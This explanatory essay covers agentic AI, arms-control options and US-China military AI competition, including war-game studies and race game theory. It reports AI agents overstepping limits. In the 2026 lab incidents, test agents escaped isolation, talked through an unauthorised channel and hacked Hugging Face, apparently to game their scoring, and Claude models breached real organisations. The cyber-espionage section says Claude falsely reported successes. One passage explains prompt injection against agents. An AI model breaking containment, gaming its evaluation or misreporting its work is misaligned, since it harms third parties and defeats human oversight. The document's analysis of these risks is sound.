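# Non-proliferation agreements for agentic AI and the US-China arms race

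## AI agents and the kinds of agreement that could restrict them

A non-proliferation agreement for agentic AI would be an international agreement to keep certain AI agents from spreading to states and armed groups that do not yet have them. AI agents, also called agentic AI, are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and acting with little human supervision. Diplomats and researchers also discuss wider agreements that would bind the countries already ahead, in practice the United States and China. As of 4 December 2026, no binding agreement on AI agents was publicly known, so most of the discussion consists of proposals and arguments about how far experience with older weapons applies to software.

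### What makes a system agentic

A chatbot asked for a cheap flight to Geneva gives advice, while an agent opens a browser, compares fares, fills in the passenger's details and pays. This difference comes more from the software around the AI model than from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, calls the tools (a browser, a memory, control of a computer) and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

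The scaffolding runs in a loop, which starts by giving the model the goal and a list of the available tools. The model produces a plan and a first action, such as a fare search. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results to the model, which uses them to choose the next action. If the cheapest seat is gone by the time the agent reaches the payment page, the scaffolding sends the model the error message, and the model changes the plan. A memory file holds the budget, the dates and the failed attempts. The loop runs until the model reports that it has bought the ticket or some limit stops it, and no one has to check the steps in between.

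In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) divide an agentic AI system into four modules. A perception module takes in data, a cognitive module, which contains the language model, makes plans, an action module operates tools or machines, and a learning module adjusts behaviour after feedback. They list five functions that the system performs: planning, reflection (checking whether the plan still works), tool use, collaboration with people or other agents, and memory.

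A military agent can be built from the same parts. Rickli and Knappe, citing press reports, write that the US military used Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that included Anthropic's Claude model, to propose and rank targets in the war against Iran. That use is still close to advice. If a target were doubtful, a more agentic version would send a drone for a second look, revise the list and pass the coordinates to a gun crew without waiting for anyone.

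There are many versions between those two, and researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. For Rickli and Knappe, it increases with the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the goal, how independently the system carries out its task, and how well it adapts. They reserve "agentic" for systems that score high on all four, though what counts as high is a judgement. AlphaGo, the program that became famous in 2016 for playing the board game Go, scores low on most of these because it was extremely good at one goal in one closed environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also grades goal complexity and generality in levels. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five dimensions, including temporal coherence, which is the ability to keep memory, context and intent consistent over time.

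Lassiter and Bent also find that the term has no standard definition, even among the companies that build agents. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system accomplishes a task independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model controls the process, directing its own steps and tool use. Marketing has made the term even less clear. Rickli and Knappe cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agentic AI actually did.

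*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a somewhat better sign. Its more than 100 contributors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic in the US and of Tsinghua University, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab in China. Its glossary describes an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. So experts from both countries can work with one definition. A definition that would hold up in law would be harder to write, though. The glossary is not binding, and a note beneath it limits its wording to that document.

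"Agentic" also covers two properties that negotiators would want to separate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to act intentionally, from autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A system with access to a missile battery that must ask an officer before every step has considerable agency but little autonomy. A landmine acts without any human involvement but plans nothing, so it has autonomy with little agency. Rickli and Knappe instead treat some autonomy as a precondition of agency. Separating the two seems more useful for an agreement, because states could then limit either what an agent can reach or how long it runs without a person, and a government might accept one limit and refuse the other. The drawback of limiting autonomy is that it is a design decision, which whoever runs the software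 can often reverse.

### Weights, models, agents and weapons

An agreement has to attach to some object, and public debate tends to mix up the candidates.

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes as the parameters that define how a model behaves. They fit in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

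A model is a program, made up of weights, that takes an input and produces an output. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. An agent is a system whose scaffolding lets the model act in a loop.

An autonomous weapon system differs from an AI agent. It is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that dives at anything with the heat signature of a tank meets that description, even if it contains no language model and makes no plans. More importantly, an agent that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides before anything fires. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore leave that agent unrestricted, along with agents that plan supply convoys or break into computer networks.

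The distinction also affects where controls can be effective. Scaffolding is ordinary software, and a competent team that already holds capable weights can write its own. A rule against possessing "agents" would therefore be hard to enforce once others had the weights. It makes more sense to restrict access to the weights and the chips that run them, and to regulate conduct by specifying which weapons or decisions are off limits to agents.

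### Five kinds of arms control

Arms control means any agreed restraint on developing, possessing, spreading or using a military technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts agreements by which stage of a weapon's life they apply to.

The last stage an agreement can restrict is use. The Hague Declaration of 1899 forbids expanding bullets in war, but CNAS notes that police forces regularly use them, so the ban prohibits one use of the bullets and leaves them in circulation. The counterpart for AI would be a promise that no agent will ever order a nuclear launch, which would place no limits on models or data centres themselves.

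Bans on development or possession apply before a weapon is used. Under the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel landmines, states that know how to make the mines agree not to produce or stockpile them. An AI version might forbid building or keeping agents for breaking into another country's nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Such a ban could have the same membership problem as the landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, argues that a ban is hardly successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it.

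Numerical limits allow a weapon but cap how many each side may have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that five naval powers could keep, and CNAS identifies avoiding a costly naval race as a primary motive for signing. This kind of limit suits agents poorly because model weights are very easy to copy, and the number of agents a state can run at once depends mostly on its chips. Negotiators who wanted a numerical limit would probably have to cap chips or compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a model.

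Non-proliferation agreements apply at the earliest stage, by limiting who can obtain the technology. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. A similar agreement for AI would withhold advanced chips, the weights of the most capable models, and perhaps paid online access to those models.

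Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of tests, are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability. The 1963 hotline agreement gave Washington and Moscow a direct teletype link but did not limit either country's nuclear weapons. A channel for two governments to warn each other that an AI agent is out of control would also be a confidence-building measure.

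Any of these can take different legal forms. CNAS lists binding treaties, customary law, non-binding texts and tacit understandings. It also calls arms control the exception among states, because the rivals that most need it trust each other least. It considers a ban on all military uses of AI likely infeasible because the technology has many civilian uses, but says limits on particular uses may be possible. CNAS wrote this in October 2022, before agents built on language models were in wide use. Its reason for doubting a full ban has become stronger since, because an agent that books flights and one that ranks targets can run on the same model weights.

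### Denying others and restraining oneself

These agreements differ in who gives something up. In denial, those who have a technology keep it from those who do not, and give up little besides some sales. In restraint, a state forgoes a weapon, or a use of one, that it could have had. CNAS describes a state's interest in arms control as a balance between its desire to keep a weapon and its desire to restrain an adversary's use of it. Denial restrains the adversary while letting the state keep its own weapon, which probably explains much of its appeal. It also does not require an agreement. The United States limits the sale of advanced chips to China without China's consent.

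The United States and China are both near the frontier of AI, so an agreement between them cannot consist only of one denying technology to the other. China has no reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place, and the United States would hardly sign the reverse. They could agree to mutual restraint, but it would last only while it did not leave both of them exposed to somebody else. Suppose they both give up agents that attack the control systems of power grids, and a year later a third government or a criminal group is running such an agent on downloaded weights. Each country is then bound by a promise that no longer protects it, and officials who never liked the promise have a good argument for dropping it. This might take less than a year, since Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The two powers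 would therefore need to jointly deny the technology to others if they want their own restraint to last. Historical cases also support joint denial, since CNAS finds arms control more feasible when it depends on fewer states, and denial keeps that number small.

How much an agreement should rely on restraint by its parties, and how much on stopping the spread of agents, depends on the use. A promise to keep agents away from nuclear launch orders requires almost nothing of countries without nuclear weapons, so restraint by the nuclear powers can be nearly enough. With agents for cyberattack, the spread of the technology is most of the problem. In either case, third countries would have little reason to help the United States and China withhold agents from everyone else while the two powers use them freely. The nuclear powers had to offer promises of their own in the Non-Proliferation Treaty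 for a similar reason.

It is an open question whether a country can deny technology to a rival and also agree on restraint with it, and the US and Chinese governments are now trying both at once. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Bessent saw no conflict between this understanding and the two countries' competition. He may be right about a promise that requires little of either side. An agreement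 on what each may build would be under more strain, because China would be accepting limits on its own work while the United States was withholding chips from it.

### What exists at present

The Shenzhen understanding is unwritten, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The United States and China also have a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, both confidence-building measures. At the United Nations, governments agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it will be legally binding. At a summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a separate, non-binding pledge on responsible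 military AI. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that neither the United States nor China signed. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and no known treaty limits AI agents as such, caps the compute behind them or grants inspection rights, though all of these have been proposed.

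## What armed forces use AI agents for and how that can go wrong

Most publicly known military AI agents do staff work. They sort intelligence, draft plans and monitor computer networks, and a person usually decides what happens next. Agents that steer weapons are mostly still in trials. The evidence is much better for the United States than for China, because the Pentagon announces many of its programmes and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) announces few.

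The current American push began on 9 January 2026 with a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asks in it for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. He creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth is knowingly accepting a higher risk of malfunction to move faster.

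The Pentagon has adopted AI quickly. By June 2026, 1.5 million of its workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Much of this use appears to be paperwork, such as reports to Congress.

### Planning and decision support

A planning agent receives the commander's objective, the positions and supplies of friendly units, and any intelligence on the enemy. It produces alternative plans, called courses of action, with timings and forces, and revises them when something changes. The commander picks one or sends them all back.

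Thunderforge was an early American attempt at this. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. Planners at the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would be the first to use it, to draft campaigns and allocate forces across a whole theatre. That summer the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents. More suppliers followed in 2026, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use.

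The larger successor is Agent Network, which the department launched on 25 June 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes a shared network of agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, so that individual units do not have to build their own tools. The first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means predicting where a target will be. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The launch is weak evidence that officers already rely on the network.

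Hegseth's memorandum describes Agent Network as covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, promises to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Both statements can be true if agents do everything up to the strike and an officer then approves the strike, but that officer would be judging material that agents had gathered, ranked and summarised.

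Much of the public evidence on the Chinese side concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, and found that the PLA had requested DeepSeek's models in tenders. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. They were describing a system they had built, and the number of scenarios doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

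Tenders and papers show what the PLA wants to buy or study, but they don't show that any unit depends on it. Two analysts interviewed for Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) said that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way, which seems too strong given the tenders. The same caution applies to the Americans to some degree. In April 2026 Rickli and Knappe judged that many real-world uses of agents were still experimental and that the agents had proved rather limited in effectiveness.

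### Intelligence analysis

An AI intelligence agent uses intercepted messages, satellite images, informants' reports and public sources to write an assessment. Normally an analyst checks the draft and takes responsibility for it before anyone acts on it.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced the agency's first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analysis platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, and that Ellis said people would keep making the important decisions.

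The decision may be hard to separate from the analysis in this way. A president deciding whether to strike a suspected missile site usually hasn't seen the raw intercepts, so leaving the decision to a human won't necessarily correct an error in the written assessment.

### Cyber operations

Agents act with the least supervision on computer networks, where all the work is done in software and events move too fast for a person to approve each step. A defensive agent reads network logs and alerts, diagnoses problems, and sometimes responds, for example by cutting off a suspicious connection. An offensive agent looks for weaknesses in someone else's network and exploits them.

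The US Army uses defensive AI agents on a small scale. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes Task Force Lexington, which Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026 with about a dozen people. The task force began with a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. It trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network, and then lets them work on the real one. Human operators check the work and retrain the agent before the pair moves on to another task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, says the agents get the same limits as a human beginner and that none has strayed so far. He also says the plan is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

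The most detailed public case of offensive use points to China. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The model also reported successes that had not happened, which must have slowed the operators down. China usually denies such accusations, and the attribution rests on Anthropic's word. If Anthropic is right, cyber espionage is the one use on this list in which a group sponsored by the Chinese state has already used AI agents against real targets.

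### Drone swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up a task. The software receives an area or a mission from the operator and video from the drones, then plans flight paths and divides the targets among the drones. It does not have to include a language model. The operator supervises the swarm, and each system's rules determine whether the operator must approve each attack.

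In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which a single soldier controlled more than 200 drones. The broadcast was meant to impress, and it did not establish how the swarm would cope with an enemy's jamming. If the operator spent only five seconds checking each drone, checking 200 would take almost 17 minutes. So one person can set the swarm's task and call it off, but can hardly judge what each drone is about to hit.

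The American counterpart, Swarm Forge, is also at the trial stage. The Pentagon picked 25 companies from 133 applicants to demonstrate or observe autonomous systems under human oversight at an event in Florida in June 2026, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command in October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the officials in charge had set deadlines for working out the details.

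### The false report about a Chinese ship

The simplest way for any of this to go wrong is an error that nobody catches. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes an error that nearly caused a confrontation. According to the article, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

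The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells what CNN's sources described. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from a ship's manifest and secret signals intelligence. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence, discovered where it came from and called off the operation.

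This account comes entirely from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Several other outlets carried the story without independently confirming it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and no later official confirmation or denial is publicly known. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. So the description of the report as "entirely false" and the claim that it "almost started a war" both depend on one source. Some retellings go further than the sources did. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the stakes to World War III, whereas CNN's sources described a plan to intercept and board one vessel.

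It seems reasonable to believe that the military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a bad AI-assisted report. It is much harder to say how close this came to causing a war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. That mistake was made without AI, and it angered China but did not lead to fighting. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, though it would probably have taken further escalation to start a general conflict.

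The 2026 episode also involved little autonomy. A person prompted the chatbot at both steps, and people chose to act on the result. AI seems to have made a guess look more convincing and spread faster. An analyst might once have passed the finding to a colleague, flagged as uncertain, but this time it went out in the format of finished intelligence. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community.

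Experiments outside the military suggest that readers are poor at catching such errors. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers, and sometimes followed an answer they knew was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Intelligence analysts have training that ordinary test subjects lack, and experienced analysts did catch the mistake about the ship, but aircraft were already in the air when they did.

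### Manipulation, speed and chain reactions

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Armies have long used decoys and forged documents to fool each other's analysts, and the same tricks can fool an agent. A newer trick is to put instructions in a document the agent will read, which can redirect it because a language model takes in both data and instructions as text. A human analyst who falls for a forgery has colleagues who may disagree, but a forgery that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy, in every headquarters that uses it. A third government or a militant group that wanted the United States and China to fight would also have good reason to try this.

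The main protection against all of this is a person who checks the agents' work, and speed weakens that protection. If agents propose 200 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them, the officer has 18 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a summary and a confidence score, but not to look at the underlying images or ask whether the building has recently changed hands. Commanders could slow the agents down or add officers, and in peacetime they probably would. In a war, they will find this hard to justify if they believe the enemy isn't waiting. A source familiar with US policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

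The risk grows when both sides use agents, because each side's agents react to what the other's do. Stock markets have already had a less dangerous version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and the Dow Jones index fell around 9 percent, much of it within minutes, though no trader had decided to crash the market. It recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Exchanges have since tightened the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt two rival militaries.

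### How a crisis could unfold

These problems can combine. Suppose China's coast guard starts stopping cargo ships bound for Taiwan, and American and Chinese warships gather nearby. Both militaries use agents for network defence, intelligence and planning, and both require an officer to approve every movement of forces.

At 02:00 an American cyber agent detects an intruder in the network that schedules fuel deliveries to bases in Japan. The intruder is a criminal gang that rents servers in China, but the agent reports the PLA as the probable source because the timing and many earlier cases suggest it. The agent's standing permissions allow it to disrupt an intruder's connections without asking, and it does so. This also disables a relay for a Chinese coastal radar that runs in the same data centre as the gang's server.

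On the Chinese side, a warning agent now detects a cyberattack and a dead radar, which is much like what the first minutes of an air strike would look like. The agent recommends moving mobile missile launchers out of their shelters because a strike could destroy them there. The duty officer has ten minutes to decide. He approves the move because it seems defensive, and leaving the launchers in place would be unforgivable if a strike were coming.

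American satellites pick up the launchers at 02:40. An AI intelligence agent connects them with the intrusion in the fuel network and drafts an assessment that China is preparing to fire. A planning agent offers three options, and the admiral on duty chooses the mildest, sending bombers towards the area as a warning. Chinese radar further down the coast detects the bombers.

By 03:30 both governments are waking their leaders. The American briefing covers an intrusion and a missile movement, and the Chinese briefing covers a cyberattack, a blinded radar and approaching bombers. The reports in each briefing seem to confirm one another, but they all stem from one wrong guess about a criminal gang. The leaders have perhaps half an hour before the bombers come within range.

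People approved every movement of forces, and no agent fired anything. The chain of events might have stopped if one officer had asked how certain the first attribution was, or if a Chinese official had called to ask about the radar. Officers without AI could also have made each of these mistakes, but more slowly. An analyst working by hand might have needed a day to connect the launchers with the fuel network, and during that day somebody might have identified the gang. Most crises would not go this way, because several unlucky things have to happen together.

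War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Even if neither government lets a machine make the launch decision, AI used for early warning can give leaders an inaccurate picture of an incoming attack, and AI that suggests responses can push them towards more aggressive ones. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise argues that governments find it easiest to disavow the scenario in which an algorithm decides to launch on its own, and that AI's military effects arise across whole organisations more than from any single model.

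### War games with language models

Researchers can test whether models lean towards aggressive options, at least in simulation. The first widely cited attempt was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in January 2024. They had language models play the governments of eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

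The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms even when the game began peacefully. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most erratic model. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

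Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more recent set of games in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, so it could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The study covered 21 games and 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

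There are good reasons to doubt that these alarming results show much about how real military staffs would behave. The models had no citizens to lose and may well have played the game as if writing fiction, where a nuclear crisis that ends quietly makes a dull story. The menu of actions offered nuclear use on every turn. A real president also has advisers and allies and would be very afraid, and no government has proposed giving a chatbot the president's role. Payne's paper was a preprint and covered only 21 games.

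*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, addresses part of this objection by comparing language models with people. The researchers gave the same fictional US-China crisis to language models and to more than 100 national security experts, who played in teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions, including how much force to use. The experts were also playing a game, so the experiment doesn't settle how either group would behave in a real crisis. It does suggest that a model can seem sensible on most questions and still differ from human experts on when to use force.

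These games are weak predictions of nuclear war but better evidence about the advice AI agents would give. Like the models in the games, a planning agent reads a situation and proposes what to do next. Payne's deadline result is worrying because military staffs constantly work to deadlines. The sensible next experiment would put real officers in charge and vary only whether an agent drafts their options.

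### The laboratory incidents of 2026

Games can't show whether agents stay within the limits people set for them, but events at AI companies in 2026 provided some real evidence. Between 11 and 13 July, unknown attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a test of hacking skills.

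METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had been involved in the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, which would make the attack a by-product of pursuing a good score.

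Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest test took place in April. In September the company disclosed a fourth case.

These incidents are limited evidence about military agents. The agents were in hacking tests, so their task was to break into things, and an agent that schedules fuel trucks would be much less likely to attack a stranger's network. People also regained control in every case. But these companies probably understand their models better than any military customer does, and their isolation still failed. General Eubank's statement that no Army agent has strayed is only modest reassurance, because such incidents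 can take time to discover. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI knew who was responsible. If the agents had belonged to the US military and the hacked systems to China's, or the reverse, the victim would have had those four days to reach its own conclusions about the attack. A hotline would have been of little use during that time, because the government that owned the agents would have denied the attack in good faith.

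## Why rivals speed up at the cost of safety

In his memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth accepted imperfect alignment in order to move fast. A far more cautious defence minister could make the same choice if he expected the other side to hurry. Research on AI races tries to explain why. It mostly deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely). Both go beyond today's military agents, but the reasoning applies to any technology that gives an advantage to whoever has it sooner and becomes more dangerous when its makers rush.

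### The security dilemma

No higher authority protects states, so each looks after itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the resulting security dilemma, in which making one state safer tends to make others less safe. Suppose the United States and China both want only safety, and the United States builds agents that defend its networks by tracing intruders back to their servers. Chinese officials see software that can get into Chinese servers, so they build their own, and American officials conclude that they were right to worry. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains that, by Jervis's argument, states with compatible aims can still end up competing and even at war.

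*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when a state's defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so building one alarms the neighbours less than building tanks. With AI agents, defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart, because an agent that finds holes in its owner's network to patch them can also find holes in someone else's.

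Whether AI favours attack or defence is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, as well as the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each government therefore has to guess how strong the other is, and a careful planner will usually guess high.

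### The race as a game

A simple game with invented numbers shows when this pressure is strong enough to make restraint fail. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race to deploy powerful military AI agents. If both hold back, each gains 5, perhaps from money saved and a calmer relationship. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead and both gain 0. Racing also brings a chance p of a catastrophe, such as an accidental war, in which case each country loses 100 instead of receiving the payoff above.

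If B holds back, A can also hold back and get 5, or it can race and expect 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p. The two options are equally good when p is 5/110, or about 4.5 percent.

If B races, A expects −100p from racing and −10 − 90p from holding back. Racing is better for A at any p below 100 percent, because B has already created the danger and holding back would also mean losing the race.

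So below 4.5 percent, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint doesn't help much, because each country would gain by breaking it.

Above 4.5 percent, A no longer wants to race against a rival that holds back. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by leaving it, but mutual racing is stable too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who may each run off after a hare if they suspect the others are about to.

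| Expected payoff to country A | p is 2% | p is 10% | p is 10% with one racer, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A races alone | 7.8 | −1 | −1 |
| B races alone | −11.8 | −19 | −19 |
| Both race | −2 | −10 | −20 |

A stag hunt can be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. With p at 10 percent, A should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent sure that B will. With p at 5 percent, just over the threshold, A would have to be more than 95 percent sure. The main difficulty is then for each country to see what the other is doing.

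The danger probably also grows with the number of racers, since two projects can go wrong and each pressures the other to cut corners. The last column of the table sets p at 10 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two. If B races, A expects −20 from racing and −19 from holding back. Holding back is then best whatever B does, and neither country needs a treaty to hold back. But if B races, holding back is better by only one point, so slightly different numbers would reverse the result.

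Governments don't know p. Their beliefs about it determine which game they play, and those beliefs may differ. Suppose the true figure is 10 percent but B's leaders think it is 2 percent. B will race whatever A does. A's leaders, whose estimate is correct, will then race too, because a payoff of −10 is better than −19. One overconfident government is therefore enough to start a race between the two, and so is A's mistaken belief that B is overconfident.

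In the same example, safety research can also leave both countries worse off. Suppose researchers cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 percent. If the two countries had been holding back, they faced no risk and got 5 points each. Now each is tempted to race, and if both do, they share a 4 percent risk and expect −4 points each. Safety research can still be worth doing, but its benefits depend partly on what rivals do with it.

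Beliefs about the prize matter as much as beliefs about the danger. If A thinks racing alone would bring 50 instead of 10, it will race against a restrained rival as long as p is below 30 percent. Describing AI as a contest with one winner therefore makes a race more likely, even if the description is wrong.

Experts disagree widely about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) collects survey results in which median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. These figures are close to the threshold in the example only by coincidence, but they show that informed people could fall on either side of such a threshold.

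### The same split in published models

Other models lead to a similar conclusion under different assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, finds a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and acceleration by either harms both. The outcome depends on whether that shared harm exceeds the extra value a country expects from accelerating alone. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 points more than finishing second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent. The extra value is then 2 points. If the shared harm is below 2 points, both countries accelerate. If it is above 2, normal development by both is stable, but so is acceleration by both.

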